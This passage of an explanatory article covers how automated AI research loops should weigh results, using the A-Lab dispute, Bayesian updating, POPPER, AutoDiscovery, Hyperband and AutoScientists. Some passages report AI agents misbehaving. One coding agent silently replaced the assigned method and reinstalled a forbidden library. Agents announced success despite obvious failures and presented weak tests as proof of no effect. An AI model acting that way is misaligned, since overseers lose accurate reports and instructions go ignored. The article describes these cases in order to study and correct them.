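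For example, even if CDO1 predicted the response in new cells, it might not cause the response. Researchers would have to change the gene's activity and irradiate the cells again to find out. If the prediction failed, the hypothesis might be wrong, or the cells might have been in poor condition.

Zitnik proposes that scientists choose which experiments to run, while AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses against the results and records which hypothesis led to each result. That division makes sense when an experiment takes weeks, because a loop can produce hypotheses far faster than a laboratory can test them. The same imbalance exists in materials science, where AI has identified millions of stable crystal structures but laboratories have made only several hundred, according to *From prediction to realization*.

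Robots can shorten the wait. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected language models to Eve, a robot built for drug discovery, so that the system could test its own hypotheses on brewer's yeast. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, says the system needs little human intervention.

But a robot's measurements still need interpreting. Researchers can compare an agent's conclusion with the truth in a simulation, but in a real laboratory they usually have only the measurements. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) gave agents noisy measurements of simulated alloys, then scored the final alloy on its true properties.

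### The A-Lab dispute

In November 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days, out of 58 targets. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks. Software compared the peaks with those expected from the target. If the synthesis seemed to have failed, the software changed the recipe and the robots tried again.

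Chemistry World reports that Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon pointed out "very serious problems". He accepted that the robots had made something, but disputed what it was. With other chemists, he re-examined the data in a 2024 paper. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 materials that A-Lab had classed as full successes:

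- For 24, nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted arrangement, and a known material could explain the pattern.
- For 18, the predicted pattern fitted the measured one very poorly.
- For 8, the A-Lab team had replaced the predicted structure with another one when checking the fit.
- For 3, the compound was already in a standard database.

The most common problem is telling ordered crystals from disordered ones. In a crystal containing tin and antimony, for example, the two elements can sit in a regular arrangement (ordered) or share the same positions at random (disordered). A-Lab's predictions were for ordered crystals, but chemists already knew many of the disordered versions. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two versions produce nearly identical diffraction patterns. One of the materials A-Lab reported as new was probably a relative of Naples yellow, a pigment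 that the ancient Egyptians used.

Sometimes the pattern showed which of the two was present. An ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen should have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees. That peak was missing, and the rest of the pattern matched a mixture that chemists had studied for years.

Leeman and colleagues argue that A-Lab looked for evidence of its target material without checking whether known materials explained the X-ray pattern equally well. They conclude that it discovered no new materials. VentureBeat reported that Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab project, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

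Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say in *Author Correction*, published in Nature in January, that "new" meant new to A-Lab's prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding 4 inconclusive. This lowers the success rate from 71% to 63% (36 of 57). The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

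The critics were therefore right about novelty, but it is less settled what the robots made. The A-Lab team did the re-analysis itself, although outside reviewers assessed it, and it used the original diffraction patterns. When an ordered and a disordered crystal give almost the same pattern, reading it more carefully can't show which one the robots made, and telling them apart would take a different kind of measurement.

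The correction came more than two years after the original paper. By then, other researchers had repeated the original figures. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review from the same month as the correction, still credited A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

A small check before publication could have prevented much of this. Of the 36 full successes, 24 had the ordering problem. If an expert had examined five of the 36, chosen at random, the chance that none of the five had the problem would have been about 0.2%.

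## Updating beliefs from results, failures and null findings

In a research loop, the proposer reads the record of earlier experiments before it suggests the next one, so a false result can spread much faster than A-Lab's claim of 41 new materials spread among researchers. How much weight the proposer should give a recorded result depends on how good the test was and on what share of the loop's ideas work.

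### What one positive result is worth

Bayes' rule combines these two things. In odds form, it is

odds that the idea works, after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting a result if an idea works, divided by the chance of getting it if the idea doesn't.

Suppose 5% of a loop's ideas work, odds of 1 to 19. The test detects 80% of working ideas (its power) and also passes 5% of useless ones (its false-positive rate), so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.80/0.05, or 16. After a positive result, the odds that the idea works are 16 to 19, a probability of 16/35, or 46%. Equivalently, of 1,000 ideas, 50 work. On average, 40 of those test positive, as do 47.5 of the 950 useless ones, so 46% of the positive results come from working ideas.

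An independent replication that also comes out positive multiplies the odds by 16 again. They are now 256 to 19, or 93%.

Nobody knows exactly what share of ideas work, but the share of positive results in the log gives a rough estimate. With a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, a loop would get positive results 5% of the time if none of its ideas worked, and 8.75% of the time if 5% of them did. If the share of working ideas drops to 1% as the loop uses up the easy improvements, a single positive result is right only 14% of the time, and a positive replication raises that to 72%.

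### Why running the same code again adds so little

Now suppose that 3% of the useless ideas have a code fault that always gives a positive result, such as an agent's edit that lets the challenger train on the test passages. The table covers the same 1,000 ideas.

| Stage | Working ideas left | Faulty ideas left | Other useless ideas left | Chance that a remaining idea works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
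| Before testing | 50 | 28.5 | 921.5 | 5% |
| One positive result | 40 | 28.5 | 46.1 | 35% |
| Second positive, same code | 32 | 28.5 | 2.3 | 51% |
| Second positive, new code without the fault | 32 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 90% |

Rerunning the same code removes nearly all of the useless ideas that passed by luck, but none of those that passed because of a fault. Of the useless ideas that passed once, 41% pass again, so the second result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.41, or about 2, instead of 16.

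A third positive result from the same code would lower the probability to 47%. Working ideas fail one test in five and faulty ideas never fail, so an unbroken run of successes begins to suggest a fault.

Here, two results count as independent if a useless idea that passed the first test is no more likely than any other useless idea to pass the second. If a loop multiplies the odds that an idea works by 16 after every successful rerun, a bug that makes a useless idea pass each time will soon make the idea look almost certain to work. Someone should ask what could have made both results wrong and design the next test to remove that cause.

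### Crashes, weak tests and precise zeros

Bayes' rule also applies to negative results. A negative from the test with 80% power has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, and lowers the chance that an idea works from 5% to 1.1%. A negative from a test with only 20% power might also be logged as "no improvement", but its likelihood ratio is 0.84 and it lowers the chance only to 4.2%.

The cap on weight updates could fail to show a gain in three ways. The examples use the practical margin of 0.003 and a standard deviation between seeds of 0.002.

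| Outcome | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The processor ran out of memory after two minutes | Nothing about whether the cap helps |
| Weak test | Three seeds each, average gain 0.0002, 95% interval from −0.0043 to 0.0047 | Very little, since the gain could be well above the margin |
| Precise zero | Ten seeds each, average gain 0.0002, 95% interval from −0.0017 to 0.0021 | Any gain is probably too small to matter under these conditions |

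The average gain is the same in the last two rows, so the difference between them doesn't appear in a log that stores only the average. Agents in the 936-agent society often presented weak tests as proof of no effect.

A crash is neutral evidence about an idea only if good and useless ideas crash equally often. Ambitious changes probably crash more, so a loop that records every crash as a failed idea will drift towards small, safe edits. The loop should record the cause of each crash and allow a limited number of repairs before abandoning the idea.

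### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

Some experiments run to completion without testing anything. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper with little human help, three of which failed. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the planning and evaluation, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran the experiments.

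One proposed method was a new way of planning in unpredictable environments. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. The coding agent treated the delay as an error and replaced the method with a simpler, standard one. It then compared the replacement with a baseline in a simple game in which a character must cross ice without falling into a hole. Neither ever fell in, so the comparison could not have shown an advantage even if one existed. The agent also used only one random seed.

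In another attempt, the agent rebuilt a published baseline and accidentally fed it zeros instead of the rewards it should have learned from. The baseline scored 95% below its published level. A separate line of code blocked the new training signal from reaching the part of the model it was meant to improve. The evaluating agent correctly concluded that the experiment was not a valid test. If the loop had recorded "new method gave no gain", it would have discarded the idea without testing it.

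The failure on multi-agent games shows how an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a crash. The agent kept installing an outdated software library despite instructions to use a different one. When an unrelated error appeared later, it blamed the library it had been told to use and switched back to the outdated one.

The fourth attempt made good use of a negative result. It tried to detect jailbreaks by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varied. The method missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks, depending on the setting. An agent then investigated why, and found that well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, which the detector treated as a sign of safety. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions at a conference for AI-written research. One of its revised hypotheses was that the method would lose to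 simple baselines on JailbreakBench, although the original goal was to beat them. This prediction carried little risk because the method had already failed, so the tests on a second benchmark are stronger evidence.

Trehan and Chopra also found that agents announced success despite obvious failures, and traced this to evaluators reading the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs. Whatever updates the loop's beliefs should therefore read the evaluator's own output. The study covered four ideas, too few to show how common these failures are. People stopped most of the failing experiments, and the models date from 2025.

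### Adam and the choice of experiments

A loop learns more from an experiment when the competing hypotheses predict different results. Ross King and colleagues built an early laboratory robot on this principle. It studied baker's yeast, which makes some amino acids with enzymes whose genes biologists had not identified. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, which calls the robot Adam, says it chose experiments to minimise the total cost of identifying the genes.

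Suppose there are 16 candidate genes, and so 16 hypotheses. The robot can grow yeast strains that lack particular genes, with or without certain nutrients. If eight hypotheses predict that a strain will grow and eight predict that it won't, either result rules out half of them. Four experiments that each halve the remaining hypotheses leave one gene, while testing the genes one at a time could take 15 experiments. If all 16 hypotheses predict growth, the experiment can't help choose between them, however cheap it is. In a 2004 trial, King's team reported that its selection strategy cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

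The robot officially named Adam, Eve's predecessor, followed at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* reports that it combined a logical model of yeast metabolism with searches for similar genes in other organisms to propose which gene makes which enzyme. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments a day. King's team confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments, which was a much better replication than having Adam repeat its own work, though the same team also ran Adam.

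Adam's process of elimination could find the right answer only if it was among the hypotheses that Adam's model could express. Negative results were also ambiguous, because removing a gene may not affect growth if another gene can make the same enzyme. A language model can propose a much wider range of hypotheses, but they are rarely precise enough for a program to work out what each one predicts.

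### POPPER's falsification tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses written in ordinary language. A broad claim such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use as a signal) can't be tested directly, so one agent proposes a narrower test, with a null hypothesis that should hold if the broad claim is false. This agent sees only the names and descriptions of the data columns, so it can't look for a test that the data happen to favour. A second model checks that the test is relevant, and another agent writes the code and obtains a p-value.

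POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that stays valid even if testing can stop at any time, and multiplies the e-values together. The formula is *e* = κ · *p*^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5/√*p*. For an error rate of 10%, POPPER accepts the claim once the product reaches 10. The ZAP70 example took four rounds.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
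|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to others in the pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Are ZAP70 and the pathway's genes active in the same tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the pathway's? | None | None | None |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The last product should be about 61.7 (2.67 × 23.1). The printed figure is half of that, as it would be if the test with no p-value were given a p-value of 1. This is cautious and does not change the verdict, but it treats a missing result as a negative one. In a closer case, a failed run could keep a true hypothesis from being accepted.

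With a 10% limit on the error rate, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of false hypotheses and 58% to 64% of true ones on three sets of problems. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well on one of the sets but took nearly ten times as long. Without the relevance check, the error rate on the two biology sets rose to 30% or more. The error rate also depended on the model, and with Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses on one set.

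The guarantee therefore depends on a language model correctly judging what a hypothesis implies. The checker rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while people passed 77%. Huang and colleagues made their false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data. Errors could be more common in real datasets, where many variables are related for uninteresting reasons.

Even if a test's error rate is correct, the fraction of accepted hypotheses that are true depends on the fraction of tested hypotheses that are true. Huang and colleagues point out that if every hypothesis given to POPPER is false, every one it accepts is false. On the most varied set, POPPER accepted 63.8% of true hypotheses and 10.3% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 6. At those rates, if 5% of a loop's hypotheses are true, one that POPPER accepts has about a 25% chance of being true.

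### AutoDiscovery's search for surprise

POPPER needs someone to supply a hypothesis. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gives a system only a dataset and lets it search for results that change a language model's beliefs.

The system prompts the model 30 times to judge whether a hypothesis is true, runs an experiment, and prompts it 30 more times with the results included. Suppose 24 of the first 30 answers are "true", but only 3 of the second 30 are. The system adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" to the first set, so the starting belief is 25/32, or 0.78. It then adds the second set, which gives an updated belief of 28/62, or 0.45. Because the belief has crossed 0.5, the result counts as a surprise. The system builds a tree of hypotheses, each developed from earlier ones, and favours branches that have produced many surprises or that it has rarely visited.

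With 500 experiments on each of 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field were also surprised by 67% of its findings, compared with 11% to 21% when the search used other rewards, such as the model's rating of how interesting a hypothesis was. They spent about a minute on each hypothesis, so their surprise is weak evidence that a finding would be new to a specialist.

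Surprise is a reasonable guide to what to investigate next, but it is poor evidence that a finding is true. A bug or a chance correlation can be as surprising as a real discovery, and by Bayes' rule, a positive result deserves more doubt when the hypothesis was unlikely to begin with. Most of the surprises were shifts from "supported" to "unsupported", which a weak test could produce by missing a real effect. The researchers' own check found that about 98% of the experiments on one dataset were valid and correctly coded, but it did not test whether the findings hold on new data.

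Pooling the votes is also questionable. In an update from February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. Its belief fell from 0.96 to 0.51 after it read 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, as if the starting belief had not counted. Pooling the votes gave 0.74, which they present as the proper Bayesian answer. But if the facts on each side are equally strong, their combined likelihood ratio is 1, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.96. Pooling treats the model's repeated answers as new observations, although they are repeated readings of the same evidence.

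The update added a useful option for the model to decline to answer. A loop can then distinguish a hypothesis with strong evidence on both sides from one with no evidence either way.

### What a false entry does to later proposals

Suppose the loop records a result that is 46% likely to be right as "the cap helps". The proposer then suggests refinements, such as a different cap for each layer. If 20% of the refinements work when the cap helps and 1% work when it doesn't, about 10% will work on average, half the 20% that the proposer would expect from the record.

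The false entry can also appear to gain support. Refinements built on faulty code inherit the fault, so they score well too. Agents may also write several summaries of the same run, and a later agent that reads them may count them as separate results.

A memory entry should therefore point to runs, as the claim ledger does, and include the probability that the claim is true. The possible entry below uses probabilities from the code fault example.

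| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Capping updates in all layers lowers bits per byte by at least 0.003 in five-minute runs on web text |
| Confidence | 35% after the first test, 90% after the replication |
| Evidence | Runs 728 to 747, then runs 790 to 809 with rewritten code |
| Shared weaknesses | Both sets of runs used the same evaluator |
| Built on this claim | Entries 12 and 15 |
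| Status | Active |
| If retracted | Date, reason, and the runs that showed the problem |

What to believe after a retraction depends on the reason for it. If a bug produced the positive result, nobody has tested the idea properly and its chance returns to 5%. If a careful replication found a precise zero, the chance is far lower. Either way, the loop should reopen entries 12 and 15, and keep the retracted entry so that the proposer doesn't suggest the idea again as if it were new.

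#### Giving AutoDiscovery a memory

The original AutoDiscovery asked for the model's starting belief without showing it any earlier findings, so it could count nearly the same result as a surprise many times. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) first gave the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. In runs of 200 experiments, this lowered the average number of surprises from 85 to 53. Retrieving these 25 worked slightly better than giving the model all the earlier hypotheses and results.

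The paper describes 37.5% of the original surprises as spurious, but that figure is a net change. The memory removed about 45 surprises per run and created about 14 new ones, in which earlier findings led the model to expect the wrong result. This can happen without any false entries in the memory, because true findings can mislead a model that applies them to a case that only looks similar.

Changing which hypotheses the search tested increased the number of lasting surprises it found, while using the updated beliefs as the reward made no difference. The new version skips duplicates, prefers hypotheses unlike earlier ones, and drops any whose expected answer changes by more than 0.2 when the model is given the memory. It found 31% more lasting surprises than the original search, and 13% more than the original with duplicates removed. The same model and kind of memory both guided this search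 and scored it, which probably inflates the result.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting. That is a serious problem if the memory contains a false finding. A replication is the experiment most likely to expose the error, but the filter drops it as redundant because the memory makes its outcome look settled. A loop with such a filter needs to reserve some experiments for retesting entries that many others depend on.

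In *BayesEvolve*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace the usual archive of high-scoring attempts with explicit predictions of how good each candidate is, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. Their system needed fewer evaluations than language models guided by an archive, but they tested it only on artificial optimisation problems.

### A robot-navigation loop with and without one researcher's judgement

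In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a loop in the style of autoresearch to teach a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. Their earlier version had drifted into refining whatever scored best. In the new version, before training starts, an agent writes a prediction on an experiment card, along with the result that would count against it, and neither can change once the experiment runs.

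The loop ran twice. In one run, before choosing a direction, agents consulted kkanbu, a store of 54 linked statements about one researcher's judgement. One of the statements, for example, is that a score without an explanation isn't a real result. The other run had no such store. Both runs covered 11 lines of research, and the score was a weighted average of success rates at six obstacle densities.

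| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Completed experiments whose prediction failed | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best newly trained controller | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Best score with a filter added after training | 92.4 | Not tried |

The cards seem to have been enough to keep the record honest, since the agents reported failures just as often in the run without kkanbu. Kkanbu also did not clearly improve the scores. The score of 92.4 came from a filter that stops the robot from steering into obstacles, and the agents chose the filter's setting from five options based on the same densities used to compute the score.

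The run without kkanbu reached 91.0 by learning from two failures. In the first, a change made the controller less sensitive to obstacles, which suppressed its only means of avoiding them. In the second, giving the controller more capacity and incentive also failed. An agent then examined the controller's 8.65 million training examples and found that the expert in them never sidestepped. With new examples that included sidestepping and braking, the same kind of controller went from 78.7 to 91.0.

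But agents in seven lines of research had to reach that diagnosis separately before any of them acted on it, and they tried the same braking reward in four experiments across three lines. In the run with kkanbu, a failure in one line influenced the design of another within a day. Zhang and colleagues credit kkanbu with carrying the lesson over, but they had frozen its contents before the run. The lesson must have reached the second line some other way, perhaps in the text of a question to kkanbu or through the person operating the loop. A different researcher operated each run, so the comparison can't separate kkanbu's effect from the operator's.

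The cards' verdicts also lose information. One experiment without kkanbu improved the score by 2.6 points, but the agents marked it as falsified because the card had predicted at least 3. That verdict is right for the prediction, but a later proposer that reads only "falsified" could discard a useful change. In the other run, a card records "falsified (null)" for a change that lowered the average by 1.5 points over three seeds. The scores varied widely, with a 95% interval from about 12 points worse to 9 points better, so the memory should have recorded this as a weak test.

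## Dividing compute between searching and checking

Running more seeds can make a weak test useful, but it leaves less processor time for new ideas. In about 33 hours on one processor, a loop could try 400 changes with one five-minute run each, or it could try fewer changes and give each one longer training, more seeds, or a check with independently written code.

### Successive halving

The usual way to try many ideas on a small budget is to stop most of them early. In successive halving, every challenger gets a short run, the best ones get a longer run, and so on until one is left. The original version keeps half of the challengers each time. This example keeps a quarter:

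| Round | Challengers | Units of training each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 64 |

The total is 256 units, compared with 4,096 for training all 64 in full. If each run can continue from where the previous one stopped, the total falls to 208. Runs can't always be continued, because many training programs lower the learning rate on a schedule that depends on the planned length of the run.

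The method works only if good challengers score well early. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) describes a limit on how far a challenger's score can be from its final value, which shrinks as training continues. Two challengers can be ranked with certainty only once this limit is less than half the gap between their final scores, so closely matched challengers need longer runs.

### When short runs give the wrong ranking

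Short test runs can favour changes that mainly help short runs. In one trial of *AutoScientists*, a team of agents working on Karpathy's task, about half of the total gain came from halving the batch size, which roughly doubled the number of weight updates that fit into five minutes. A model that trains for days gets plenty of updates anyway, so the larger batch might work better for it. Tests on small models can similarly favour changes that mainly help small models.

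Researchers can measure the problem by training a dozen varied challengers at both lengths and counting how many of the 66 pairs finish in the same order. A result near 50% means the short runs are useless for ranking. If the figure is low, repeating the short runs with new seeds helps explain why. If the two sets of short runs rank the challengers differently, the problem is noise, and more seeds would help. If they agree with each other but not with the full runs, only longer runs will help.

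If short and full scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 challengers survives the first cut about 95% of the time when the correlation between the scores is 0.8, about 70% when it is 0.5, and 25% when there is no correlation. A loop can keep monitoring whether the short runs predict full scores by promoting one or two rejected challengers at random in each round. If they do as well in the longer runs as the challengers that passed the cut, the short runs aren't helping.

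Hyperband is designed for cases where nobody knows how informative short runs are. It runs successive halving several times with different starting points, which Li and colleagues call brackets. In their example, the longest run is 81 passes through the data, and each round keeps a third of the candidates:

| Bracket | Candidates at the start | Passes before the first cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 81 | 1 |
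| Second | 27 | 3 |
| Third | 9 | 9 |
| Fourth | 6 | 27 |
| No early stopping | 5 | 81 |

The second bracket was the best of the five for tuning a small digit-recognition model. Hyperband, which runs all five, did nearly as well without the best one having to be known in advance, but it can take up to five times the work of a single bracket. In larger tests on three image datasets, Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search, but repeating only the most aggressive bracket did much better still on two of them. Running only the most aggressive bracket is therefore the better choice when short and long runs have already been shown to agree well. *Hyper-Tune* (2022) is designed to learn the right bracket from the results as they come in.

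Hyperband returns the candidate with the lowest loss seen so far, which still needs a retest on fresh seeds and data.

### Search policies as budget rules

Research agents usually don't start with a fixed list of candidates, so they also have to decide which earlier version to build on. Autoresearch always builds on the current best version. Tree search keeps several branches open. Monte Carlo tree search, a common form, adds a bonus to the average score of branches that the agent has rarely tried. This treats the choice between branches as a bandit problem, the standard model of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

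AIRA2, the agent built by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, chooses which candidate to build on by rank. If there are *N* candidates, the chance of choosing the one ranked *r* is proportional to (*N* − *r* + 1)^(1/*T*). With four candidates and *T* = 1, the chances are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With *T* = 0.25, the top candidate has a 72% chance and the bottom one 0.3%. Because only the order of the scores matters, a candidate with an absurdly high score caused by a bug is no more likely to be chosen than any other top-ranked candidate.

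More elaborate search policies don't necessarily produce larger improvements. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same language model, code editor and budget of 100 experiments on each of 18 machine-learning tasks. They ran every agent three times per task and measured improvement on hidden test data as a share of the range from the worst possible score to the best. The second version of The AI Scientist, which uses tree search, averaged 0.193, and autoresearch averaged 0.192. The agent that used Monte Carlo tree search came last.

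Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search does well when many small edits help, and that broader search does better when few edits help. They built a seventh agent that starts greedily and branches out when progress stalls, and it beat the other six. They designed it after studying the other agents' results on this benchmark, so a test on new tasks would be more convincing.

A bandit rule can also split a checking budget among findings that await confirmation. The method by Lin and colleagues scores each finding by dividing the natural logarithm of its e-value by its number of observations. A finding with an e-value of 8 after three observations scores 0.69, and one with 16 after eight observations scores 0.35. The method then draws a random number around each score, with a wider spread for findings with fewer observations, and tests the finding with the highest draw next. Findings that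 gain evidence quickly get most of the budget, but those with few observations still get some.

### More ideas or more confirmation?

He and colleagues propose judging a search policy by validated discoveries per unit of cost. For the 400 runs, this can be calculated under some simple assumptions:

- 5% of the ideas work, and each of these lowers bits per byte by 0.004. The rest do nothing.
- Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.002 for every version.
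- The baseline's average is already known accurately, and the loop compares every idea with it.
- Later ideas are as good as earlier ones.

| Plan | Ideas tried | Expected true adoptions | Expected false adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, adopt at a gain of 0.003 | 400 | 13.8 | 25.4 |
| One run each, adopt at a gain of 0.006 | 400 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Five runs each, adopt at an average gain of 0.003 | 80 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
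| One run each, then four new runs for any gain of 0.003 or more | 287 | 8.3 | 0.02 |

In the last plan, about 28 ideas reach the confirmation stage, and only the average of each idea's four new runs counts. Confirmation takes 28% of the budget. The plan finds more than twice as many working ideas as a plan that gives every idea five runs, because most useless ideas get only one run.

The first plan still finds the most working ideas. If false adoptions have no effect, it produces the better program, so it can be a sensible way to search. But most of its adoptions are false, and its advantage disappears if each false adoption makes the program worse by about 0.0009 on average, which is less than half the noise in a single run.

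The result is sensitive to the last assumption too. If the loop runs out of good ideas after the first 200, the extra trials in the first plan add mostly false adoptions. The calculation also leaves out code faults. If 3% of the useless ideas had a fault that made them pass every time, the last plan would adopt about 7.8 working changes and 7.6 faulty ones, and rerunning the same code wouldn't distinguish them.

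### What AutoScientists gained from discussion

Shanghua Gao, Ada Fang and Marinka Zitnik at Harvard University designed AutoScientists to avoid running wasteful experiments. The system normally has three analyst agents that propose experiments and six agents that run them. The analysts post their proposals on a shared forum, where other agents can criticise them before the experiments use any compute.

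The agents also keep a shared record of dead ends, which lists the change in score and the reason for each rejection. An analyst must explain what is different this time to propose something in a rejected range. When agents shared no information, five of six separately rediscovered the same first improvement.

On Karpathy's task, AutoScientists took 34 experiments to reach a score of about 0.978, and autoresearch took 65. In a second comparison, both systems started from a program that AutoScientists had already improved to 0.9777 and could read the record of dead ends. AutoScientists accepted 7 improvements in 93 experiments and lowered the score to 0.9730. Autoresearch accepted none in 100, even though it keeps any change that lowers the score. It never proposed the change that became AutoScientists' first improvement.

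#### Were the seven improvements real?

AutoScientists requires small gains to be tested on a second seed, but that rule lets through too many useless changes to establish which of the seven accepted changes helped. Their gains average about 0.0007, which is about the same as the noise floor. One of the seven was a "noise-floor recalibration" of the starting program, which sounds like a new measurement rather than a better program, so six is probably the fairer count.

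The system's total gain of 0.0047 is more convincing, because the best of 93 runs of an unchanged program would score about 0.0017 below that program's average. However, the agents saw scores on the same validation text throughout, so the gain was measured on development data. Each system also ran only once in this comparison.

AutoScientists' advantage is less clear in runs from the original starting point. It led by 0.0013 after 50 experiments, which is less than two standard errors for a difference between two runs. In longer runs, autoresearch ended slightly ahead, at 0.9773 after 83 experiments, compared with 0.9777 after 71 for AutoScientists.

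A protein task provides stronger evidence for the team. Three AutoScientists runs reached an average correlation of 0.838 with the measured results, compared with 0.809 for three autoresearch runs, and the spread within each group was much smaller than the gap between them. When the researchers applied the best method, unchanged, to all 217 datasets in the benchmark, it reached a correlation of 0.700, compared with 0.657 for the previous best method.

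On 24 biomedical tasks, AutoScientists ranked 8.3 percentile points higher than autoresearch on average. The two tied on 14 tasks, and three drug-discovery tasks account for nearly all the difference. Treating the tasks as a random sample gives a standard error of about 5 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

#### What the matched budgets leave out

These comparisons give each system the same budget for experiments but not for language models. On the biomedical tasks, AutoScientists used about $3,985 of language model time and autoresearch used $910. Each system was also allowed 144 hours of processor time, which would cost about $430 at $3 an hour. With model and processor costs combined, AutoScientists cost more than three times as much as autoresearch. The same money would pay for three runs of autoresearch and another test of the best result.

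Criticising proposals makes more sense when experiments are expensive. A five-minute run costs about 25 cents at the same price, so a discussion among several agents can easily cost more than the experiment it prevents. Even a long discussion would cost little compared with a week of training on many processors.

Adding agents doesn't always improve results. On Karpathy's task, where lower scores are better, teams of two, four and nine agents all finished at about 0.9777, while a team of 14 finished at 0.9821. The researchers recommend a small pilot to find the team size beyond which results stop improving.

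### Which check to run next

A check is worth running if it is likely to find errors that earlier checks missed. Its value can be estimated as

errors caught per dollar = (errors still present × share the check catches) / cost

The table applies this to the about 15 changes from the faulty-code example. The costs and detection rates are invented, except for the hourly rates of $4 for an agent and $150 for a researcher, which come from Anthropic's study of alignment failures.

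| Check on all 15 changes | Cost | Errors caught | Errors caught per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four more seeds each | $15 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| A model reads each edit and catches half of the faults | $7.50 | 3.8 | 51 |
| An agent rewrites each change and runs it, catching 90% | $75 | 6.8 | 9 |
| A person reads each edit for ten minutes, catching 80% | $375 | 6.1 | 1.6 |

Running more seeds was the best use of compute earlier, when luck was the main source of error. It now helps very little because the confirmation stage has already removed the lucky changes. The estimates need updating after every check. Once the model has read the edits, only half of the faults remain, and a rewriting agent from the same model family may miss many of those too.

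A fuller calculation would subtract the working changes that each check rejects by mistake and weight errors by the harm they do. A false adoption that the loop can easily undo does less harm than one that many later experiments build on or one that ends up in a published claim. The most compute-intensive checks should therefore run just before many experiments build on a change or a published claim relies on it.

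### When to stop a line of work

In AutoScientists, the agents reopen their discussion when experiments keep failing, for example after ten without an improvement. In one run, the system accepted about 11% of its experiments. At that rate, ten failures in a row happen by chance about a third of the time. At the 3% rate in Kahn's account of autoresearch, they would happen about three-quarters of the time. Reopening the discussion after ten failures is reasonable because it takes little compute, but ten failures are a poor reason to abandon a direction.

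If *n* independent runs in one research direction all fail, the 95% upper limit on that direction's success rate is about 3/*n*. A hundred failures therefore suggest a rate below 3%. If a typical success there gains 0.002, another run would gain at most 0.00006 on average. A direction in which 5% of runs gain 0.004 averages 0.0002 per run, so the loop should switch to it.

The limit applies to the proposals the agent is making, and a different agent may still find something. Stopping would have been justified after Autoresearch failed a hundred times, yet AutoScientists found improvements starting from the same program. Before giving up on an important direction, it is worth trying a different agent or a broader search. Someone should also rerun the incumbent, because a lucky stored score can make good changes look like failures.

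As gains get smaller, confirming them eventually takes too much compute. With a standard deviation of 0.002, detecting a gain of 0.004 with 80% power takes three or four runs of each version. Detecting a gain of 0.001 takes about 50, because a gain one quarter the size takes 16 times as many runs to detect. If the practical margin is 0.003 and no known candidate is likely to reach it, the loop should stop, even if it could still find smaller improvements. Whoever runs the loop should write this rule down at the start, before they have a promising result to protect.

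### Human time

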